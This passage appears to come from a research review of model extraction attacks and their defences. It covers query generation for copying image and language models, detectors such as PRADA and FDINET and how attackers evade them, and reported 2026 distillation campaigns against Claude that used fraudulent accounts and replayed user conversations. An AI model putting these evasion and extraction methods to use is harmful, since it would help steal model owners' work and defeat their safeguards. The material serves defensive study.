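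On graphs, natural data gave little or no advantage. *GraphIP-Bench* tested twelve attacks with the same query budgets against a model that classifies products by what customers buy together. At the smallest budget, the best data-free attack agreed with the victim on 72.9% of test items and the best attack with real data on 64.5%, though the second figure varied enormously between runs. With 20 times as many queries, the figures were 82.1% and 83.7%. The victim's small size may partly explain the result. Its layers had only 16 units, so it was probably closer in difficulty to the small census network that Tramèr and colleagues copied with random points than to a photograph classifier.

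Generated text can even make better queries than real text. *Last One Standing* (2023) used 2,000 queries to attack each of its text classifiers, which were built on the language model GPT2-XL. On at least two of the four datasets (one of news items, one of questions), text written by a GPT model produced a better copy than text from the victim's own source.

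## Whether lacking natural data makes an attacker easier to detect

With the same query budget, generated images give a worse copy than photographs do, but an attacker may accept a worse copy or be able to send more queries. Withholding natural data could still help by making the attacker easier to detect. An attacker without suitable photographs has to send something else, and an owner who recognises such queries can refuse them, answer them falsely or close the account. How well this works depends on how much the attacker's queries differ from those of ordinary customers, and on how many customers the owner is willing to mistake for attackers.

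### Distances between one customer's queries

PRADA, the detector Juuti and colleagues named their paper after, measures how far each query lies from the same customer's earlier ones, regardless of what the query shows. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary customers' inputs to behave similarly. Altered seeds do not, because the attacker sets the distance. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by 0.1, the new image lies √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the old one, or less if some pixels are already fully black or white. A long run of such queries produces spikes in the distribution of distances instead of a bell curve.

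For each customer, the detector works as follows:

1. The victim assigns the new query to a class.
2. The detector computes the distance from the query to each stored query of that class and records the smallest.
3. It stores the new query for later comparisons only if this smallest distance is above a threshold, which is the mean of the distances recorded for the stored queries minus one standard deviation. This keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
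4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests the rest for normality.
5. It raises an alarm if the test statistic W falls below a limit δ, which the owner chooses.

The statistic comes from the Shapiro–Wilk test:

W = (Σ_i a_i · d_(i))² / Σ_i (d_i − d̄)²

Here d_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean, and the constants a_i reflect how a sorted sample from a bell curve would be spaced. W is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve and lower otherwise, so a higher δ catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

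To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 ordinary customers who each sent 6,000 images. Some sent images from the victim's own benchmark, some sent American postal digits or Belgian traffic signs, and some sent random pixels. Juuti and colleagues divided the queries into blocks of 50 and measured the share of blocks that raised an alarm. They also imitated a car approaching one sign after another, using series of 30 photographs of the same sign. The table shows how many queries each attack made before triggering the alarm.

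| Victim and δ | Random points, then line search | Altered seeds (Papernot and colleagues) | Altered seeds, random class | Altered seeds, random colour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – | 0% |
| Signs, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 | 0% |
| Signs, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 | 0.6% |
| Signs, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1%, without the car |

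The seeded attackers began with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, and when the detector caught them, it did so within 120 queries of the switch to synthetic images. On digits, an attacker stopped then has little more than the 83% agreement that 100 seeds alone provide. An attacker with 500 real digits could reach 93% without synthetic queries, and probably without an alarm, since the simulated customers who sent MNIST digits set off none. Keeping digits scarce would therefore have helped the defender here, because it would have forced the attacker to send queries that the detector catches.

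But PRADA does not detect a lack of natural data as such. Customers who sent only random pixels set off no alarm on the digit model, and PRADA did not flag the attack that began with 5,000 random points until the attacker changed methods. An attacker who sends only noise might therefore escape detection, although noise of varying brightness, like that used by Roberts and colleagues, could disturb the distances between queries enough to raise an alarm.

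Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm for about every eight customers who send 6,000 queries, because each of them fills 120 blocks. That rate excludes the simulated car, whose series of similar photographs set off many alarms at δ = 0.94. An owner who sells a sign classifier to car makers would have to choose a lower δ and would then miss the random-class attack.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can evade it by sending between 3 and 10 extra queries for each useful one. Juuti and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because they calculated the number of extra queries without constructing them. The highest ratio against the digit classifier was 14,274 extra queries to hide 1,600 useful ones. At $0.001 per query, this raises the bill from $1.60 to about $16, which would deter few attackers. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that PRADA's detection failed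 completely outside the single-client setting of the original tests.

### A filter that judges each query alone

Knockoff Nets sends natural photographs, and the spacing between them may not be unusual. Atli and colleagues therefore built a filter that ignores the customer's history and checks whether each image resembles the victim's training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. They took a ResNet-101 network pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained a new last layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Training this layer takes minutes on an ordinary processor once the features are available.

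They tested the filter on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs. They also measured how well the attack worked when the victim shuffled its probabilities among the classes before answering flagged queries. The last two columns give the copy's accuracy as a fraction of the victim's.

| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Ordinary queries passed | Copy, true answers | Copy, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
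| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 56% | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 99% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The filter detected photographs from OpenImages, which it had not seen in training, at almost the same rates. It failed only when the victim classified general objects, because that victim's training images look like ImageNet. Three earlier out-of-distribution detectors did no better there, catching at most 13% of the attacker's queries when Atli and colleagues set them to pass 95% of ordinary ones.

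The figures for shuffled answers assume that the filter catches every attack query. This is nearly true for signs and retinal scans, but for objects, 37% of the attacker's queries would receive true answers, so the copy would presumably do better than 0.40. The owner would also shuffle the answers to 44% of ordinary queries. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the victim's, accuracy for customers would drop from 74.6% to about 42%.

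For a specialised model, by contrast, an attacker who lacks natural data seems easier to detect. The more specialised the task, the fewer suitable images outsiders have, and the easier it is to recognise whatever they send instead. The experiment supports this only for attackers who send general photographs, because Atli and colleagues did not test the sign filter on sign photographs from another source.

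### Misleading answers to unfamiliar queries

An attacker can learn from refusals which queries stand out. Plausible false answers hide this and also degrade the attacker's copy. Shafran and colleagues altered their victim model only as an experiment, but others had already developed a defence on the same principle.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that the attacks of the time sent mostly inputs about which the victim was unsure. They trained a second network to give the correct class a low probability, and blended its output with the victim's:

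answer = (1 − α) · V(x) + α · M(x)

α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

V(x) holds the victim's probabilities, M(x) the misleading ones, m is the victim's highest probability for x, τ is a threshold, and ν is 1,000. With a threshold of 0.9, if the victim's highest probability is 0.91, α is about 0.00005 and the customer gets almost exactly the victim's probabilities. If it is 0.89, α is about 0.99995 and the customer gets almost exactly the misleading ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the victim to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when shown unrelated images, to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

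They tested the defence against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 photographs from another dataset, and against Jacobian-based augmentation from 150 real seeds. They report that it lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and customers' accuracy by less than 0.5%. In their most striking example, a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an older defence that distorts every answer. But customers lost about seven points of accuracy in that comparison, from 98.2% with the unprotected model to 91.1% with the protected one.

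In *MisGUIDE*, Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) object that such a defence always misleads a customer whose query it flags by mistake. Their version gives a flagged query a random answer only some of the time (with probability 0.7 in the main experiments). They judge whether a query is unfamiliar by extracting its features with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and measuring how far those features lie from the average of each class. They tested both defences on a CIFAR-10 victim against attacks that train a generator from scratch.

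| Measure | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy, DFME | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Copy's accuracy, DisGUIDE with probabilities | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| Copy's accuracy, DisGUIDE with labels only | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Customers' accuracy | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Either defence would defeat these attacks. This counters the claim that a generator makes withholding natural data pointless, at least for generators that start from random weights. Adaptive Misinformation lowered customers' accuracy by 18 points here, far more than Kariyappa and Qureshi reported. Both defences have a setting that trades customers' accuracy against the copy's, so testing each at only one setting cannot show which is better.

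Even with MisGUIDE, the share of wrong answers that customers receive rises considerably, from 4.5% to 8.2%, whether or not anyone is attacking. The vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 with about 98% accuracy, better than the victim model it was protecting, so an owner with such a network might do better to sell its predictions rather than the victim's.

### Features, reconstructions and a second test of PRADA

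*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks using the victim's internal features. It stores 20 to 100 training images per class that the victim recognises with high confidence. For each new query, it measures the distance to each stored image of the predicted class at five depths in the network, which gives 100 to 500 distances. A small classifier turns these distances into a verdict on the query, and the detector averages the verdicts over 50 or 500 queries from one customer.

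They also reran PRADA. The table gives the share of 500-query attack batches that each detector caught and the share of ordinary batches it wrongly flagged.

| Victim's task | Detector | Altered seeds | Related photographs | Generator from scratch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 100% | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | FDINET | 91% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | PRADA | 97% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
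| Traffic signs | FDINET | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | PRADA | 100% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Faces | FDINET | 95% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | PRADA | 98% | 28% | 23% | 1% |
| Skin cancer | FDINET | 94% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PRADA caught attackers who made their queries by altering a few seed images, as Juuti and colleagues had found, but it missed most of those with thousands of photographs and most of those with none. On CIFAR-10 it flagged attackers with photographs less often than it flagged ordinary customers. PRADA therefore detects one method of making queries, which happens to suit attackers with a little data.

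FDINET's results fit the idea that an attacker without natural data is easier to detect. Even with 50 queries per batch, it caught virtually every batch from the DFME generator and 80% to 100% of batches of related photographs. However, it had an advantage with the photographs, because Yao and colleagues had trained it to recognise attackers on other images from the same collections the attackers used. Faces were the exception, which makes them the fairest test, and FDINET caught 84% of face batches of that size.

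Ordinary customers are also hard to define. Yao and colleagues drew ordinary queries from the victim's own benchmark and treated photographs from another collection as a sign of attack. But a customer who photographs road signs with a different camera also sends images that are related to the benchmark but not drawn from it. Juuti and colleagues had warned that detectors may raise many false alarms if they expect customers' inputs to match the training data, so they tested PRADA with Belgian signs.

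Attackers can evade FDINET too. In one test, evasion took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. On each of the four tasks, the increase was smaller for the attacker using Knockoff Nets with related photographs than for the one using DFME. For faces, Knockoff Nets needed 2.5 times the original number and DFME needed 5.4 times. In another test, an attacker who adapted to the detector reduced its success against related photographs on CIFAR-10 from 80% to between 32% and 51%, but the detector still caught all of DFME's batches. Both kinds of evasion required some in-distribution images, so an attacker with no data could not have used them as tested.

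A different approach tests whether a network trained on the victim's data can redraw the query. *SAME* (2023) hides parts of each training image and trains a network to restore the whole. It then trains an auxiliary copy A of the victim on the restored images. For a query x with reconstruction x̂, the score is

score = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖V(x) − A(x̂)‖²

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Slightly altered real images are easy to reconstruct, so the score also counts disagreement between the victim and the auxiliary model.

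*SAME* reports how many ordinary queries the detector flags when the owner insists on catching 95% of attack queries. These figures are for 1,000 queries on digits and 6,000 on CIFAR-10:

| Attacker's queries | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of 200 real seeds | 27.4% | 56.7% |
| Natural images from another collection | 1.3% | 44.0% |
| Generator trained from scratch | 0.0% | 12.5% |

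Here, a few real seeds made the attacker hardest to detect, whereas PRADA detects those queries most easily. An owner could run both detectors, but even the generator's images are hard to filter on CIFAR-10, where catching 95% of them means flagging one ordinary query in eight. The digit result for natural images is also less reassuring than it looks, because those images came from EMNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. The detector could evidently tell one collection from another, so it might also flag a customer's own handwriting.

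### Queries that match those of ordinary customers

Atli and colleagues state a limit that applies to every detector of unfamiliar inputs. Against natural inputs much like those of ordinary customers, such a detector does no better than chance. To see why, suppose a filter flags every input in some set F. Write P_a(F) for the share of the attacker's queries that fall in the set and P_b(F) for the share of ordinary queries that do. The filter's advantage over flagging at random is

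P_a(F) − P_b(F)

This difference was 99% − 1% = 98 points for traffic signs and 63% − 44% = 19 points for general objects. If the attacker's queries have the same distribution as the customers', the difference is zero for every possible set, so even a sophisticated filter flags the same share of the attacker's queries as of the customers', however many it flags in total.

Even examining traffic in bulk cannot reveal an attacker whose queries have the same distribution as ordinary ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models, compares a batch of incoming queries with a reference set of ordinary ones. It represents traffic that includes an attacker as a mixture, (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of ordinary queries, P_a is the distribution of the attacker's queries, and ρ is the attacker's share of the traffic.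 The mixture differs from ordinary traffic by ρ(P_a − P_b). A larger batch lets the owner detect a smaller difference, but the difference is zero if P_a equals P_b.

An attacker with natural data may still be detectable. One who selects only the photographs on which the substitute is least certain sends a different mix from a customer's, even if every photograph is in-distribution. A large number of queries may also reveal an attack, but the attacker with the best data needs the fewest. That attacker can make a good copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with only a few thousand queries, and many honest customers presumably send more than that. Atli and colleagues consider charging everyone in advance for over 100,000 queries. This would make it expensive to split an attack among accounts, but it would also exclude customers who need only a few predictions.

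### Whether queries from a diffusion model pass

If a public generator could supply queries that look like customers' photographs, an attacker without natural data would be as hard to detect as one who has it. *DiMEx* claims that the images from its diffusion model look natural enough to defeat detectors that examine the distribution of queries, such as PRADA.

Its own results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time without a defence and 61.2% of the time against PRADA. The paper does not define success, but the 24-point fall suggests that the attack only partly evaded PRADA. PRADA may have detected the small variations that the attack makes of each promising image, since these would lie unusually close together.

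The images may also fail to pass as familiar, because DiMEx looks for images that make the victim's prediction as uncertain as possible. With ten classes, the ideal query gets a probability of 0.1 for each. Adaptive Misinformation treats a query as suspicious when the highest probability is low, so it could flag an image that looks natural to a person. *DiMEx* did not test its attack against that defence. Stealix might do better, because its better prompts produced images whose features were closer to those of the victim's real data, but this is only a prediction.

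*DiMEx* proposes a detector for its own attack, which reduced the attack's success to 21.6% and lowered accuracy for customers by 1.4 points. One part of the detector checks whether several smaller models agree with the victim. The other measures whether the features of successive queries, h_1, h_2 and so on, keep moving in a consistent direction. According to the paper, the cosine between successive movements should be about 0 for ordinary customers. For independent queries it should be about −0.5, because h_t appears with a plus sign in h_t − h_(t−1) and with a minus sign in h_(t+1) − h_t. A threshold could still separate independent queries from a directed search. But a car approaching a sign also sends images that change steadily in one direction, and the paper reports no test with such a customer.

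*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* found that, for language models, an attack that generates templates and follow-up questions was easier to detect than attacks that sample prompts from a fixed pool. Queries that looked natural were substantially harder to identify. This supports the claim that natural-looking inputs help an attacker avoid detection, but it also suggests that the way queries are generated can leave a pattern, regardless of how each query looks on its own.

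*FlowGuard* (2026) still treats data-free attackers as detectable, and proposes a detector for their attacks on systems that monitor energy networks for intruders. The detector is meant to work without knowing who sent each query, because PRADA and FDINET both need to collect enough queries from individual accounts first. It is designed for attacks such as MAZE and DisGUIDE, which train their generators from noise, so it remains unclear whether it would detect an attack that uses a pre-trained generator.

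### Detectors that depend on the attacker lacking data

Atli and colleagues' filter, Adaptive Misinformation, MisGUIDE, FDINET and SAME depend directly on the attacker lacking in-distribution data, because they detect unfamiliar inputs. PRADA depends on it indirectly. It catches attackers who have so few seeds that they must alter them, and an attacker with enough photographs has no reason to do so. The movement test in *DiMEx* also depends on it indirectly, since an attacker who already has good queries does not need to search for them.

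Withholding data and detecting queries therefore depend on each other as defences. If the data leak, the attacker gets a better copy and becomes harder to detect. While the data remain scarce, detection can make withholding them worthwhile even where withholding alone would achieve little. Atli and colleagues' attacker needed no sign photographs to copy the pre-trained sign classifier, but shuffling the answers to detected queries ruined the copy. The owner of a road-sign classifier cannot rely on this combination, because anyone with a camera can collect suitable queries.

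## Language models, where the seed data are prompts

Inputs for a language model are even easier to get than images, because anyone can write a sentence or download millions of them. Withholding natural inputs can therefore protect a language model only if some kinds of text are hard to obtain and hard to replace with other text. The inputs are single sentences for older models that do one task, and for newer models they are prompts, which range from a short question to a long programming session.

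### Nonsense queries to models built on BERT

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested whether an attacker's queries need to make sense. They copied four victim models built on BERT, a publicly released language model trained on a large body of ordinary text. To adapt BERT to a task, a developer typically adds one new layer and fine-tunes the whole network. One victim judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and another classified the sentence pairs of MNLI. The other two answered questions about a paragraph, one by picking out a phrase (the SQuAD benchmark) and the other with yes or no (BoolQ). The attacker had none of the victims' training data and fine-tuned the same public BERT model on the victims' answers to its queries.

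The attacker tried two kinds of query. One was a string of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the first victim rated 77% likely to be negative. The other used real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. The attacker made questions by drawing words from the paragraph and putting a word such as "what" in front, so the questions were nonsense even when the paragraph was real. For MNLI, the attacker made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random.

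| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Picking out a phrase (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes or no (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Failed | 66.8% |
| Yes or no, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

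The SQuAD figures are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The copies that answer yes-or-no questions are weaker than they look, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.

Hiding the probabilities and returning only labels hardly helped the owner. On the three tasks where Krishna and colleagues tested this, the Wikipedia copies lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points. These tasks have only two or three classes, so the small loss fits Atli and colleagues' explanation that a single label leaves out more information when there are more classes.

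Real inputs still helped more per query. Krishna and colleagues also trained BERT on fractions of the victims' own data with the true answers. About 8,800 real SQuAD questions gave a score of 84.1. The attacker needed about five times as many Wikipedia queries (44,000) to come close to that score, and about 20 to 50 times as many random ones (175,000 to 438,000) to match it. But even 438,000 queries would have cost only about $575. On MNLI, more queries did not close the gap. Training on a tenth of the real pairs gave 81.9%, while no copy exceeded 79.7% with up to 3.9 million queries. This fits Shafran and colleagues' results on the same benchmark.

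The paragraphs in SQuAD and BoolQ come from Wikipedia, so when the attacker sent Wikipedia text to the victim models trained on them, it was sending related data with invented questions. The queries made of random words are a better test of whether an attacker can do without natural inputs.

### Knowing the form of the task

The nonsense was useful only if it had the right form. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated but meaningful Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI copy reached 52.0% accuracy. It reached 76.3% when they paired a string of random words with a copy of that string in which three words had been replaced. The victim almost never predicts that the first sentence implies the second if they share few words, and usually predicts that it does if the second only reorders the first. Changing three or four words produces a more even mix of predictions. Uneven predictions also hamper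 attacks that use noise images.

On SQuAD, leaving out the question word and the question mark lowered the score of the copy trained on random words from 79.1 to 71.0. The attacker therefore needs to know what a valid input looks like, but a service has to tell its customers that anyway.

### Why pre-training makes meaningless queries useful

BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It has already learned from ordinary text that "dreadful" and "awful" are used in similar ways. Suppose a random string contains "dreadful" and the victim rates it as negative. Even though the string is meaningless, the attacker learns something about how the victim treats that word, and the copy can apply it to "awful" without another query. As in the idealised calculation for images, the copy mainly has to learn from the victim's answers how to use features it already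 has.

Krishna and colleagues checked this by training QANet to copy the SQuAD victim. QANet is a question-answering network with 1.3 million parameters that, unlike BERT, had not been pretrained on general text.

| Queries answered by the victim | QANet, random starting weights | QANet with ready-made word vectors | Pre-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 70.3 | 79.5 | 90.6, with true answers |
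| Wikipedia with nonsense questions | 54.0 | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| Random words | 43.2 | 55.9 | 79.1 |

Replacing real questions with Wikipedia queries lowered BERT's score by 4.5 points and that of QANet with word vectors by more than 20. Word vectors are lists of numbers learned from text, so even that version of QANet benefited from some earlier training. XLNet, a later and more capable pre-trained model, did better than BERT, reaching 89.2 with the Wikipedia queries even though the victim was a BERT model.

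An attacker who sends nonsense is therefore not without natural data, which came with the public model, as photographs do with ImageNet weights.

Meaningless queries also have a weakness, because many of the answers evidently reflect accidents of one victim's training. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random starting points. The victims' answers overlapped with a score of 90.4 on real test questions, but 41.2 on random words. Queries on which all five agreed produced much better copies. Meaningless queries work even less well when the victim can decline to answer. When Krishna and colleagues used a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the victim marked 97.2% of the random-word queries as unanswerable. The resulting copy scored 26.6 on answerable questions, against the victim's 82.1. A copy made with Wikipedia paragraphs scored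 67.6, so declining to answer gave less protection against real text.

They also trained a classifier that distinguished random-word queries from real inputs with over 99% accuracy. But they consider it suitable only where attackers cannot easily collect real queries. The detectors for images have the same limit.

### Growing a few written tasks into many

Later language models follow written instructions instead of performing one fixed task, so an attacker needs a wide range of tasks to copy one. The seed data are examples of things to ask the model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Self-Instruct* that an experimenter needs to write only a small number of these. They and their lab-mates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce the rest.

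In each round, GPT-3 received eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and wrote new ones. It then wrote inputs and answers for them. A filter discarded any instruction worded too similarly to an existing one. The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed, and 82,439 examples. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited their instructions, but only 58% of the answers were correct.

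Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material. On 119 unfamiliar language tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. For standard language tasks, a small public seed set was therefore almost as good as a company's private records. Other real data was still useful, since GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on a large public collection written in the same style as the test, and 51.6 when the generated tasks were added to that collection.

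GPT-3 learned from its own answers in this experiment, so this was not model extraction. An attacker would instead send the generated prompts to a victim model and train on the victim's answers. Those answers would replace the least reliable part of the data, so the experiment may well understate how useful such prompts are to an attacker.

The 175 tasks are public. *REFINE-AF* (2025) reused them with open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and generated 15,000 instructions in about 20 days. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) used only 21 written examples to generate programming tasks, but it started each task from concepts that the model had found in a real function from a large public collection of code. Public natural data therefore replaced much of what written seeds had provided before. ZeroGen, a 2022 method, uses no example tasks and has a pre-trained language model write a task's training data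 from scratch, but it does not involve a victim model.

### Specialised subjects

General instructions may not draw out a model's specialised knowledge. A model that answers ordinary health questions may reveal little of what it knows about rare drug interactions until somebody asks about them, and an outsider may not know what to ask. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* that earlier attacks on specialised models assumed the attacker already had access to the field and prompts from it. Their attack tries to get the specialised terms from the victim model.

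It begins with a few open-ended prompts that contain no technical vocabulary, and picks out the specialised terms in the answers. It then asks what each term means, what kinds there are, what it does and what it is part of. To choose the next question, the attacker looks at the substitute's own answer and computes its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ_i log p_S(w_i) )

Here p_S(w_i) is the probability that the substitute gave to the i-th of the answer's n words. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every word has a probability of 0.1. The attacker sends the victim the question with the highest perplexity, because the substitute's answer to it seems the least certain. The attacker also follows up broad answers and points on which the two models differ, and occasionally asks about neglected topics.

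Li and colleagues limited the attack to 500 queries and compared it with one that sent 500 real questions from public medical and economics exams. Both attacks fine-tuned the same public model, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The figures are accuracies on three medical or biochemical tests and three financial ones.

| Test | Before the attack | Real exam questions | Questions found by the attack | Target |
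|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 49.0% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 75.5% |
| Questions on medical abstracts | 55.3% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Chemicals and proteins | 24.7% | 44.7% | 43.1% | 64.9% |
| US central bank statements | 41.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| Financial headlines | 78.7% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Tone of financial reports | 65.9% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 73.0% |

The attack closed between 41% and 79% of the gap between the public model and the target. Its own queries worked better than real questions everywhere except on chemicals and proteins, and they worked better there too when the public model was Gemma. On the medical exams, 150 of its queries (59.5%) did slightly better than 500 real questions.

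An expert's prompts may still be useful despite these results. The real questions were a poor match for the financial tests, since exam questions on accounting do little to teach a model how to read a headline. With LLaMA, the attack's average lead was 3.7 points in finance but only one point in medicine, where the real questions were closer to the tests. Some of the improvement over the untrained public models may also come from learning to answer in the expected form. All six tests have short, fixed answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not cover broader reasoning or long answers.

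It is also unclear which model the attack copied. Li and colleagues describe the targets as versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for each field, but they list ChatGPT-4.1 as the target in their results. ChatGPT-4.1 is a general model with no single field to reveal, so the attacker would presumably have had to tell it which field to talk about.

Even so, the experiment undermines the simple argument for withholding expert prompts, because the attacker wrote specialised questions using vocabulary from the victim model's answers. An attacker can't do the same with an image classifier, which returns class labels or probabilities rather than pictures to use as new queries.

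### The copying of commercial models reported in 2026

AI companies use "distillation attack" for the covert, large-scale use of a commercial model's answers to train a rival. The aim is to acquire useful abilities, so agreement with the victim model matters little. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

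By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives these minimum counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic disclosed about the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Included its own customers' requests |
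| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Included its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Mostly reasoning it had already collected, sent back for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Recorded conversations with its own users |

The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The counts and attributions in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names.

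### What the prompts contained

The one sample prompt that Anthropic published in February tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic considers the prompt harmless by itself, and says an extraction campaign can be recognised when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Withholding prompts of this kind would be pointless, because anyone could write them.

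Some companies made more effort to obtain realistic requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed requests to Claude without telling the customers who had made them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed saved conversations and coding sessions, and Anthropic suspects that the company offered a free trial of one of its models partly to collect them. SenseTime bought transcripts from dealers who had logged other people's use of Claude. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently for the same purpose.

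These companies could have generated prompts cheaply, so their use of real requests suggests that real requests are somewhat more useful. A real programming session contains files, errors and changes of mind that are hard to invent. But the companies may have used customers' requests mainly because they already had them, and Anthropic's report does not compare models trained on real requests with models trained on generated ones.

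In practice, attackers seem to combine the two. Xiaomi also had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. In a letter to Congress quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI describes Chinese developers' methods as blending generated data with large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferences. For abilities in computer security, Zhipu built specialised challenges from public records of software flaws and sent them as prompts to another American company's model.

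Specialised prompts may matter less when an attacker is copying a model's reasoning ability. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a leading model can help another model acquire dangerous biological or computer-security abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the finding is a reason not to expect too much protection from keeping prompts on one subject scarce.

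### Defences against prompts, accounts and answers

Anthropic's defences cover all three. Classifiers look for prompts that try to extract Claude's reasoning. Identity checks, bans and tracing linked accounts make access harder. Other measures limit what an answer reveals. For example, Claude returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which resembles returning a label without the probabilities. The three American agencies likewise recommend detecting suspicious prompts and accounts, and subtly altering the answers to suspected attackers. Altering the answers resembles Adaptive Misinformation.

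Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that newer measures reduced the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. These measures restrict the movement of reasoning data between accounts, block attempts to extract it, and impose bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries (The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). The company puts its false-positive rate below 0.1% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

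The campaigns were so large that even if this large reduction applied equally to one the size of Alibaba's, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would remain. By comparison, Self-Instruct used about 82,000 examples to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, though modern developers want to teach their models much harder skills. The percentage also measures the reduction in data collected, not how much worse the resulting models became.

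### What an owner could still withhold

None of these defences tries to keep prompts scarce, which is surely right for ordinary text. Withholding expert task sets is a more plausible defence, particularly if they contain unpublished problems with answers that a computer can check. But an attacker can also use the victim model to write such tasks. In Anthropic's account, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests as well as answer questions. Withholding a task set is therefore most useful where the model cannot write good tasks itself.

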